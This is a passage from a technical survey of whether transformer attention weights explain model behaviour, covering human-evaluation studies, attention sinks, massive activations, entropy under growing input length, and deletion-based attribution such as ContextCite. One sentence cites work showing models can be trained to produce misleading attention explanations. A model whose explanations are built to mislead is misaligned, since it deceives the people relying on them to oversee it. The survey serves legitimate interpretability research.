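Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, survey the work that followed the 2019 papers. They found that researchers in different areas contributed to the debate without citing each other, often with evidence from only one or two tasks. Some of these researchers think the debate started too early, because nobody had a good way to define or evaluate an explanation. Others question whether attention should have to agree with gradients, since the established methods agree so little with each other. This objection would weaken the part of Jain and Wallace's argument that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted.

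Bibal and colleagues also separate local explanations, which concern one decision, from global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour. The dispute is mostly about local explanations. Attention has worked better for global explanations, especially of grammar. For example, some heads in BERT attend from verbs to their direct objects, and others from nouns to their determiners. These patterns describe regular behaviour, even if they cannot explain why the model classified a particular review as negative.

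The best case for attention as a local explanation is more modest than the claims that started the dispute. The model uses attention weights in its own computation, whereas saliency scores are calculated separately. Each weight accurately describes one step in the movement of information between positions, even when other weights would have led to the same prediction. To explain the prediction, a researcher also has to find out what the value vector contained and what later layers did with it. In the film review, the weight on "and" is correct, but it doesn't show how information from "brilliant" reached that position.

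Some methods combine attention weights with gradients to account for how later layers use each weight. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight and counts negative gradients as zero. If weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have gradients of −1 and 2, their scores are 0 and 0.8, so the token with the larger weight drops out of the explanation. Counting negative gradients as zero, however, discards evidence against the predicted class. The paper describes the integration of attention into explanation methods as underexplored.

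The most favourable evidence comes from Pruthi and colleagues, who trained "student" models to predict the outputs of a BERT "teacher" that classified film reviews. During training, some students also received the tokens that an explanation method had selected. No student received them during the test, so the explanations could not give away the answer. After training on 2,000 reviews, a BERT student matched the teacher on 92.6% of new reviews if trained without explanations, 93.6% with integrated gradients and 95.2% with attention. With 4,000 training reviews, attention explanations also raised the agreement of a BiLSTM student, which had no attention mechanism, from 71.1% to 78.1%, although another method raised it to 79.5%.

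Attention carried information that helped a student predict the teacher model's behaviour on new texts. But the teacher was correct about 93.5% of the time, so any highlights marking sentiment words would help a student predict its behaviour, even if the teacher had relied on other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter's transfer of weights to a small network was ambiguous in the same way.

*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) still considers raw attention unreliable as a faithful causal explanation, partly because weights become more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular tokens. This isn't true of every model. In OPT-1.3B, attention becomes much more concentrated with depth. A stronger reason for doubt is that models mix information between positions.

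### What people get from attention maps

Researchers who care about plausibility can compare attention with what people consider important. Bibal and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Sen and colleagues in which people highlighted the important words in texts they had to classify. The participants agreed about 70% of the time, and the attention of bidirectional recurrent networks matched their choices fairly well, particularly on words they agreed about. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) used eye tracking instead. LSTMs and convolutional networks performed better when their attention was more like that of human readers. This was not true of XLNet, a transformer that performed best of all, so a model can evidently perform well without attending as people do.

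In other studies, people judge the highlights. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) highlighted the three sentences with the largest weights in each of 166 film reviews that their models had classified correctly. Crowdworkers then compared two versions of each review and chose the one whose highlights better supported the classification.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Equal |
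|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention or random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |
| Attention trained on human-marked passages or ordinary attention | 43% | 20% | 36% |

Bibal and colleagues consider this kind of training, known as supervised attention, a promising way to make explanations plausible. Strout and colleagues' study measured preference, not speed, although Bastings and Filippova cite it as evidence that supervised attention helps people finish a task faster.

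Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both models had misclassified. The supervised model tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong classification, while ordinary attention more often highlighted evidence for the right one. They had too few cases to be sure, but if the pattern holds, highlights that people find more convincing could also make errors harder to notice. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* shows that developers can train models to produce misleading attention.

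Experts may find the highlights less useful in their work. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research articles by study design, with help from an XLNet classifier. After each article, the experts rated the highlighted words and the model's predicted probability from 1 to 5. The highlights averaged between about 1.6 and 2.6 in the reported comparisons, while the probability averaged above 4. For systematic reviews, shading behind the words scored 2.58 and bars beneath them 1.75, although people can read the length of a bar more precisely than shading. The experts felt they performed best, and were least frustrated, without highlights. The study had only five participants and averaged attention weights over every head in the last layer, so it is better evidence about this interface than about attention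 in general.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), most participants called the highlights helpful, including those who used SHAP, whose performance showed no benefit. Trust is also a poor guide. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports that attention-based explanations did not increase people's trust in a model, while other explanations did. The conclusion in its title does not follow from this result, because a misleading explanation can also increase trust.

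An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about which words the model had used.

A more demanding test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, recruited 280 crowdworkers to predict a model that answers questions about images. Some predicted whether it would answer correctly. Without practice they were right 63% of the time, slightly better than the 58% they would have got by always saying yes. Feedback on 50 practice images raised their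 accuracy by 13 percentage points. Others predicted the model's exact answer, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%. Attention maps made no significant difference to either task, with or without feedback. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) reported a similar result, with accuracies of 57.18% without attention maps and 56.87% with them.

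Results for text are no more encouraging. Pruthi and colleagues gave 30 crowdworkers 40 film reviews with highlights, then asked them to predict the model's output on 20 new reviews without highlights. Half of the reviews were ones the model had misclassified, so that workers could not succeed just by judging the sentiment themselves. Workers averaged 69% accuracy after studying attention highlights, 68% after LIME highlights and 75% after random ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that many earlier studies of other explanation methods had also failed to show a clear benefit.

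Despite these failures, the highlights may still contain information about the model, since Pruthi and colleagues' student models learned from highlights of the same kind. Those models had at least a thousand examples, compared with 40 for the crowdworkers, and had no prior opinions about how a film review should sound.

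## How attention behaves in large language models

In a large language model, the first token of a text often gets more attention than all the other tokens combined, even when it only marks the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that it receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers call such a position an attention sink, because it collects weight without contributing much content. Sinks make attention look narrower and long texts make it look broader, so a measure of its spread can change even when the model uses the same amount of context.

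### The discovery of attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across sinks while trying to run models on texts of unlimited length. A language model stores the keys and values of every token it has read, so its memory use keeps growing. Keeping only the most recent tokens would limit this, but when Xiao and colleagues kept the latest 1,024 tokens of a 65,000-token book, the perplexity of Llama-2 13B rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. It was 5.60 when they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, so the model needed tokens at those positions, but it hardly mattered which ones.

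A method called StreamingLLM always keeps the first four tokens along with a moving window of recent ones. Several models using it predicted text steadily for 4 million tokens. It doesn't give them a longer memory, because they still lose everything between the first four tokens and the window.

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so irrelevant tokens must still receive weight. The first token tends to receive this surplus because every later position can attend to it.

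This also explains why removing a sink does so much damage. Suppose that in the earlier head, with weights of 0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the token with 0.80 is a sink whose value vector is close to zero. Without that token, the softmax raises each of the other weights to 0.25. The head's output becomes about five times as large, and later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training. In a removal experiment, the opening tokens would rank as by far the most important in the book, although the model performs almost as well when four line breaks replace them.

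### The link to very large activations

Sinks tend to occur at positions with extreme internal values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for a short sentence, the vectors in a middle layer of Llama-2 7B contain about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are "massive". The largest is about 2,000, while the median magnitude is 0.2. Setting the massive values to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their averages over other texts left it at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these values, even though they contain almost no information about the particular text.

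Massive activations appear at different positions in different models. In Llama-2 13B, they appear only at the first token. In Llama-2 7B, they also appear at the first full stop or line break, and in Mixtral 8x7B at some other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". Attention concentrates on all of these positions, so ignoring the first token doesn't always remove every attention sink. The sinks' contribution to a head's output is nearly identical at every position, so it works as a constant.

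*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that a few early feedforward blocks produce the massive activations, and the residual connection carries them to later layers. Layer normalisation then makes the vectors at the positions with these activations nearly identical across prompts, so their keys are nearly identical too. Heads whose queries match these keys attend to those positions regardless of the text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single entry in the input to one feedforward network controls whether massive activations appear.

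Attention sinks can also form without very large vectors. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a training method that made the first-token sink stronger while keeping the vectors much smaller. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that similar-looking sinks can result from different computations, and considers both the suppression of a head's output and communication shared between positions. A researcher who deletes every heavily weighted position as noise may therefore also delete some information.

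### When sinks emerge and what they are for

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight was above 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads met this threshold on natural text and 91% on random tokens. They then trained small models with about 60 million parameters. Sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, and did not appear when there was too little training data.

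Their strongest evidence about what causes sinks comes from changing the attention formula. They gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the model predicted text equally well. They also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately, so the weights need not add up to 1. In models with a billion parameters, this reduced the proportion of heads with a sink from 45% to about 2%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. Sinks returned when they rescaled a small model's sigmoid weights to add up to 1. This strongly supports Xiao and colleagues' explanation that sinks absorb surplus attention.

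Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and repeated mixing can make the vectors at those positions too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that an attention sink, a token where a head puts its surplus attention, limits this over-mixing by letting the head add almost nothing. For example, one head in Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker has the shortest value vector in the example and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head makes a large change when the previous token is an apostrophe and a very small one otherwise.

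If sinks limit mixing, they should be stronger in models that mix more. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on contexts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token contexts and much more common in those trained on longer ones. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads had a very strong sink (a threshold of 0.8) in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. However, Gu and colleagues, using their lower threshold, found a clear increase with size in only one of the five model families they examined.

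Barbero and colleagues also changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much further through Gemma 7B when they removed the start marker. This fits their account, but removing the marker can disrupt a model in other ways. In small models that they trained with the marker always present, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Preventing over-mixing is a plausible reason for sinks, but models can do this by other means, since the sigmoid models performed nearly as well without sinks. Models seem to need a way for a head to do nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) bases its argument on tasks in which a model must respond to a trigger, and the claim in its title applies only to softmax attention.

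### Gates and learned sinks

One alternative is to give heads an explicit way to switch off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply a head's output $y$ by a gate that depends on the current position's vector $x$:

$$y' = y \odot \sigma(xW_\theta)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps each gate value between 0 and 1. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. The average gate value was 0.12, so the gates still blocked most of the heads' output, but this was no longer visible in the attention weights. A gated model can therefore place 95% of its attention on tokens after the first while very little information from those tokens passes through the gates.

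OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a learned sink instead. Each head has a trained number $b$ that takes part in the softmax without belonging to any token:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b)+\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

The model discards the learned sink's share of attention without rescaling the rest, so the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1 (*Heads of Security*, 2026). *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that this share is between 34% and 48% in gpt-oss-20b. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes another open-weight model with the same design and credits the design with a dramatic improvement when many layers attend only to nearby tokens.

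MiniMax tested a learned sink but left it out because perplexity did not clearly improve. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. Researchers therefore can't assume that a recent model has a sink at the first token, or that a model with a learned sink has no other sink.

### What sinks do to measures of spread

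If the token with a weight of 0.80 in the five-token example is a sink, dropping it and rescaling raises the effective number of tokens from about 2.2 to 4. For a sink with weight $p$, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H = \big[-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big] + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

The part in brackets depends only on how much attention the sink gets, and contributes 0.50 nats. The other four tokens have an entropy of 1.39 nats among themselves, but only a fifth of this, 0.28 nats, counts towards the total. Most of the 0.78 nats therefore measures how attention is split between the sink and the other tokens.

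The effect is just as large in real models. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that an 8B Llama model has an average entropy of 1.21 nats (about 3 effective tokens) with the first token included and 2.61 nats (about 14 effective tokens) without it.

Dropping the sink also discards something useful. If its value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

$$o \approx (1-p)\sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{\alpha}_j v_j$$

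where $\tilde{\alpha}_j$ are the rescaled weights. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) interprets the factor $1-p$ as a gate. Suppose two heads give their sinks 0.80 and 0.99 and divide the rest equally among the same four tokens. After rescaling, both have an effective number of 4, but the first head's output is 20 times as large. A sound report gives two figures, the sink's share and the spread of the remaining weights.

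The attention sink can also distort other measures. At position 1,000, a weight of 0.80 on the first token adds 799 tokens to the mean attention distance, even if the rest of the head's weight is on the current token. The sink can also inflate the prompt's share of attention, because the first token is part of the prompt. If a head gives 80% of its weight to the first token, 10% to the rest of the prompt and 10% to the response, the prompt's share is 90% with the first token included but only 50% without it. In gpt-oss, the sink is not a token, but the raw weights can still mislead if they are not rescaled to sum to 1 before the entropy is computed. Four tokens with weights of 0.05 each would then have an effective number of 1.8 instead of 4.

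Some corrections assume that the sink's position is known. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention to decide how much each token of a response should count in training. It resets the weights of the first few tokens to the average and rescales the others, which would miss a sink at a later full stop. It is safer to look for positions that receive large weights across many unrelated texts, and then check whether their value vectors are short or nearly constant.

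A sink can also disappear for reasons unrelated to context use. When Gu and colleagues repeated a single token throughout the input, no head in the Mistral and Llama models they tested met the threshold for a sink. Every position had the same internal vector, so attention spread over the copies without affecting the heads' output.

### Why attention spreads as inputs lengthen

Softmax attention tends to become more diffuse as the number of tokens grows. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 above all the others. Its weight among $n$ tokens is

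$$\alpha = \frac{e^5}{e^5+n-1}$$

This is about 0.60 among 100 tokens and 0.015 among 10,000. Each irrelevant token takes only a little weight, but there are many more of them. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a general version. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, every weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta} \le \alpha_j \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}$$

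where $\theta$ is the temperature, a number that divides the scores and is normally 1. If $\delta$ stays fixed, all the weights shrink towards zero as $n$ grows. Veličković and colleagues show that $\delta$ has a limit in any transformer with a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and attention over the whole input. The initial token vectors come from a finite set, and neither averaging them nor passing them through continuous feedforward layers can produce vectors of unlimited size, so the scores have a limit too.

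How soon this matters depends on the head. On a computer program of about 4,000 tokens, the average $\delta$ was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. At that length, a head with a $\delta$ of 5.7 can give any one token at most about 7% of its attention. But the largest $\delta$ in Gemma 2B was 14.8, and a head with a gap that large between one token and all the others could still give that token half its attention among 2.6 million tokens. The theorem shows that every head must eventually disperse, but some may not have done so at the lengths people use.

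Veličković and colleagues also trained a one-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256 and 12.4% with 16,384. Lowering the temperature when attention was diffuse raised accuracy only slightly, to 82.1% with 256 items and 14.0% with 16,384. One reason is that a lower temperature concentrates attention on the highest-scoring item, which may be the wrong one. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) separates diffuse attention from scoring errors by testing a similar kind of network at zero temperature, where only the highest score counts. This removes dispersion, but the networks were right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items because their scores were not precise enough.

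Attention to a sink also disperses as the input gets longer. With the same scores, a sink that scores 8 above every other token receives 97% of the weight among 100 tokens but 23% among 10,000, which leaves 77% for the text. Gu and colleagues found that their measure of sinks tended to fall as inputs lengthened, and they compared models only at a fixed length. To keep its heads inactive over long texts, a model needs a larger gap between the sink's score and the others, which may be one reason that training on longer contexts produces stronger sinks.

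### Scaling the scores with length

Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with $\ln n$ can offset dispersion. If the relevant token leads by $\Delta$ and the factor is $s\ln n$, its weight becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{n^{s\Delta}}{n^{s\Delta}+n-1}$$

As the input grows, this approaches 1 if $s\Delta > 1$ and 0 if $s\Delta < 1$. The table again uses the token that leads by 5, with $s$ chosen so that the scaling makes no difference at 100 tokens.

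| Tokens | Weight on the relevant token | Effective number | Normalised entropy | Weight with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 600 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9,400 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

*TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, describes a version of this method called Scalable Softmax, in which each head learns its own $s$. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, a temperature tuned for 8 cards on a table failed at 48 cards and above, while one that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) considers a broader family of factors that grow as a power of $\ln n$.

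The same factor probably won't suit every head. *AdaRoPE* (2026) shows that the effective number of tokens grows differently with length in heads that do different tasks. A head that looks up one name should keep attending to one token as the text grows, while a head that averages over the whole text should attend to more. Another approach replaces the softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that one such function, α-entmax, can keep the weight on a fixed number of relevant tokens from shrinking as the text grows, if their scores are far enough above the rest.

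### Entropy collapse in training

Attention can also become too concentrated. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked attention entropy while training transformers for images, speech and text. Sharp drops in entropy coincided with unstable training. In one vision transformer, doubling the learning rate reduced the entropy of all the attention layers to nearly zero, and training failed.

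To test whether low attention entropy causes unstable training, researchers suddenly reduced the temperature of a vision transformer's attention to a tenth of its normal value. When they did this after 10 passes through the data, entropy fell close to zero and training became unstable. When they did it after 50 passes, entropy fell less and the model recovered, although it ended up less accurate. So forcing attention to concentrate can destabilise training, at least early on.

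The lowest entropy a head can reach falls roughly exponentially with the size of its scores, which depends on the query and key matrices. Zhai and colleagues control this by rewriting each weight matrix $W$ as

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}W$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector and $\gamma$ is a learned number. Seven of eight training configurations for a standard vision transformer failed without this change. With it, all eight succeeded, even after Zhai and colleagues removed the layer normalisation that usually helps to stabilise training.

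Low attention entropy in a partly trained model may result from attention scores growing uncontrollably, so it is not good evidence that the model has learned to pick out relevant tokens. Low entropy is not always a sign of collapse either, because attention sinks produce it in models that work well.

### Comparing lengths, layers and models

The most reliable comparison is between texts of the same length, measured at the same position in the same head of the same model, so that the number of available tokens and the head's parameters are equal. If the sink's share is lower in one text, the other tokens in that text have more weight in the head's output, although this may not affect the model's answer.

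Comparisons across lengths are much weaker. The table shows that normalised entropy can rise from 0.55 to 0.99 with no change in the scores, so dividing by the maximum does not correct for dispersion. Li and colleagues instead compute entropy over the first 256 visible positions. This removes the changing maximum, but those positions include the first token and, in a long text, exclude the most recent ones. Differences between scores before the softmax better indicate whether a head still distinguishes the relevant tokens, because they do not automatically shrink as more tokens are added.

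Researchers comparing entropy between layers should first check where sinks begin. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-2 7B attended mostly to nearby tokens in its first two layers and heavily to the first token in the layers above. A new sink could lower a head's raw entropy even if the head's attention to the rest of the text is no narrower. This is another possible reason entropy falls with depth in OPT-1.3B, since Gu and colleagues also found sinks in OPT models. In gpt-oss, some layers attend only to nearby tokens while others can attend to the whole text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this is why the model's first-token sink strengthens and weakens from layer to layer.

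Comparisons between models require the most caution, because models can differ in their sinks, gates, score scaling and tokenization. Qiu and colleagues compared a gated model with an ordinary one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on RULER, a test of long-context tasks. Only the ordinary model had attention sinks, so attention fell in very different places in the two models. Even so, after training on texts of 32,000 tokens, they performed almost equally well at that length, with the gated model scoring 79.8 and the ordinary one 79.5. When Qiu and colleagues extended the context of both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt poorly to this extension, but have no rigorous explanation.

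## Direct tests of context reliance compared with attention

Qiu and colleagues' two models performed almost equally well on long texts, although they attended to very different parts of them. Researchers can measure context reliance directly by changing the context and comparing the outputs. They can remove everything beyond a certain distance, delete a passage, shuffle the words or replace them with other text. Several recent studies run such tests and also measure attention weights, which lets readers check how well the weights predict the results.

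### Changing the input and comparing probabilities

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.90 when its context includes a certain passage, and 0.30 when someone deletes that passage. The log-probability gap described earlier, here without averaging over tokens, is:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{full context})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{context without the passage})}=\ln\frac{0.90}{0.30}\approx 1.10\ \text{nats}$$

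A negative value would mean the passage made the answer less likely. The log ratio is not very sensitive to changes near certainty. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is only 0.10 nats, although the chance of a different answer rises tenfold. Some researchers therefore compare log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which fall by 2.4 in this example and by 3.0 in the previous one.

Deleting passages one at a time can hide a model's reliance on them when they are redundant. Deleting random combinations of passages helps. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 with either or both of two passages and 0.30 with neither. If each passage stays in the context half the time, deleting one lowers the answer's log probability by 0.55 nats on average, because the deletion matters only when the other passage is also missing. With five copies of the fact, deleting one matters only when the other four are missing, and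 the average drop is only 0.07 nats. Only deleting all five together shows how much the answer depends on them.

### Truncating and shuffling the text

Early studies measured how removing context affected predictions averaged over whole texts rather than single answers. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) gave LSTM language models only the most recent part of a text. Perplexity came within about 1% of its value with all the preceding text once the models had about 150 tokens of a newspaper article or 250 of a Wikipedia article. Model size affected perplexity but not the number of tokens needed. The models needed more than 200 tokens of context for rare words but only about 10 for determiners such as "the".

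Word order mattered over a much shorter range. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing those tokens with random text did raise it. The models therefore used the distant words as a rough indication of topic.

In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters that reads up to 8,192 tokens. Most of its heads attend only to nearby text, but some heads in the top two layers select earlier tokens by content, however far back they are. On a collection of old books, perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 tokens further back than that made no notable difference to perplexity overall.

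Yet the content-based heads attended to tokens more than 5,000 positions back. If we measured context use by attention distance, we would count thousands of tokens that barely improved the model's predictions on average.

They did help with a few predictions. Tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 positions earlier became steadily easier to predict as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. In one novel, the model's prediction of a new chapter's number depended on a heading 2,300 tokens back. When Sun and colleagues changed that heading from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" of the next heading rose by more than 10. The benefits came mainly from novels and other continuous books rather than magazines and textbooks.

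A small average benefit may reflect the text being predicted rather than a flaw in the model. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) relates these results to a 2018 theorem by Sharan and colleagues, which shows that when the past and future of a sequence share limited information, lengthening the context further can improve the average prediction only slightly. A model could retrieve every name and date it needed from a long text and still improve only slightly on average, because most words don't depend on anything so far away.

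### Retraining on altered text

These experiments share a weakness. The models had never seen shuffled text in training, so some of the damage may come from unfamiliar input and not from lost information. Khandelwal and colleagues treat their measured losses as upper bounds for this reason. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, avoided the problem by training a new model for each kind of alteration. All the models had the GPT-2 design and learned from about 103 million words of Wikipedia. For a block of 512 extra tokens of context, they calculated the share of its benefit that an alteration destroys:

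$$\frac{L_{\text{altered}}-L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{absent}}-L_{\text{intact}}}$$

where each $L$ is the loss of a model trained with the block in that condition. If the losses are 3.02 with the block altered, 3.00 with it intact and 3.10 without it, the alteration destroys 20% of the benefit. The table gives results for the 256 tokens right after the altered block and for the 256 after those.

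| Alteration | First 256 tokens | Next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the preceding text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

The last row is evidence against the idea that distant context supplies only a topic, because replacing that context with earlier text on the same topic removed most of the benefit. Grammar mattered surprisingly little. Deleting everything except nouns and verbs removed only 13% of the benefit for the first 256 tokens. But when O'Connor and Andreas made similar deletions in the input of a model trained on normal text, its predictions became much worse.

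Retraining shows what information a model of this design can learn to use, while altering an existing model's input shows how sensitive that model is to the change. Context reliance concerns the existing model, so retraining cannot replace a deletion test. Deleting whole sentences or passages is a reasonable compromise because what remains is still mostly ordinary text.

### Attention and long inputs in recent models

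Recent work on long inputs found attention to be a better guide to context use than the Routing Transformer results did. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) measures how many of the most heavily attended tokens a model has to keep for its loss to stay within 5% of the original. For 2,048 tokens of web text, the estimates are 57 for a Llama model, 78 for a Qwen model and 504 for a Gemma model. Selecting tokens by attention therefore made it possible to discard at least three quarters of the text, although a 5% tolerance is fairly generous, since a rise in loss from 3.00 to 3.15 increases perplexity by 16%. When the context for the same predictions was eight times as long, the models needed 4.1 to 6.6 times as many tokens, so they did make some use of the additional text.

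Average loss is a poor measure of whether a model can find one particular fact. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tests this in 126,473 retrieval trials on small open models, some with filler that competes with the evidence. The researchers knew where the evidence was, so they measured its share of the attention, $a^*$. That share was between 0.51 and 0.77 in short contexts and between 0.17 and 0.31 with competing filler. Depending on the model, $\log(1/a^*)$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of the context length explained 2% to 8%. In two of the models, attention on the evidence still explained about a third of the variance in the loss for contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

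This is a strong result for a single number taken from attention weights, but in contexts without conflicting statements, attention on the evidence explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. The relationship also had a threshold in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Attention on the evidence could fall to about half its normal level before the model abruptly began to fail, so a moderate drop does not necessarily mean that a model has stopped using a passage. Models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters are also a poor basis for judging how well the largest current models handle competing text.

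Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, masked parts of the context in tasks with known evidence and checked whether the answer changed. The models attended to outdated facts that their answers did not use, so attention to the wrong passage is hard to interpret. Allchin then trained selectors to choose which blocks of a long text a model should keep. On a task that required combining several facts, a selector that learned from attention was right between 36% and 98% of the time, depending on the training run. The same selector scored at least 99% in every run when it learned from the blocks that changed the answer when masked. Attention contained enough information for one run to do very well, but results varied too much between runs to rely on it without checking.

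### Attributing statements to sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turned deletion into a general method for finding which parts of a context led a model to make a statement. These parts do not always support the statement, because a model can misread a sentence and write something false as a result.

ContextCite works much like LIME. It keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, repeats this with other random selections, and fits a linear formula to the log-odds of the original statement:

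$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $w_i$ is its score. The fitting procedure favours scores of zero because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 random selections were enough to identify the two that mattered.

To compare these scores with attention, Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all heads and layers and summed them within each sentence. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. In one test, they deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the statement's log-probability fell. In the other, they deleted random sets of sentences, predicted the effect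 by summing the scores of the remaining sentences, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results.

Averaged attention performed almost as well as ContextCite on Meta's Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Attention rollout was less effective here than the plain average, although it had beaten raw upper-layer weights in Abnar and Zuidema's small encoder. ContextCite has an advantage because it learns from deletions in the same text used for the test, but that cannot explain why attention did so much better on one model than on the other. If averaged attention picks out the influential sentences in one model, there is little reason to assume it will do so in another.

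Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite's linear formula to fail when many sentences contain the same information. ContextCite can also miss indirect reliance. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the source of the birth date may not affect the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this problem in conversations with AI agents by tracing a statement to its sources, then tracing those sources to earlier ones. This helped with both attention-based scores and ContextCite, but each use of ContextCite took 64 passes through the conversation, compared with one for attention.

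### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention across heads fails when only a few heads carry the relevant information. Suppose one head out of ten gives 0.60 of its attention to the sentence that contains the answer, and the other nine each give 0.20 to the same irrelevant sentence. The averages are 0.06 for the relevant sentence and 0.18 for the irrelevant one.

The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, gives each head its own coefficient. If $A_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to source $s$, averaged over the tokens of the statement, the score of the source is

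$$\tau_s=\sum_h \theta_h A_h(s)$$

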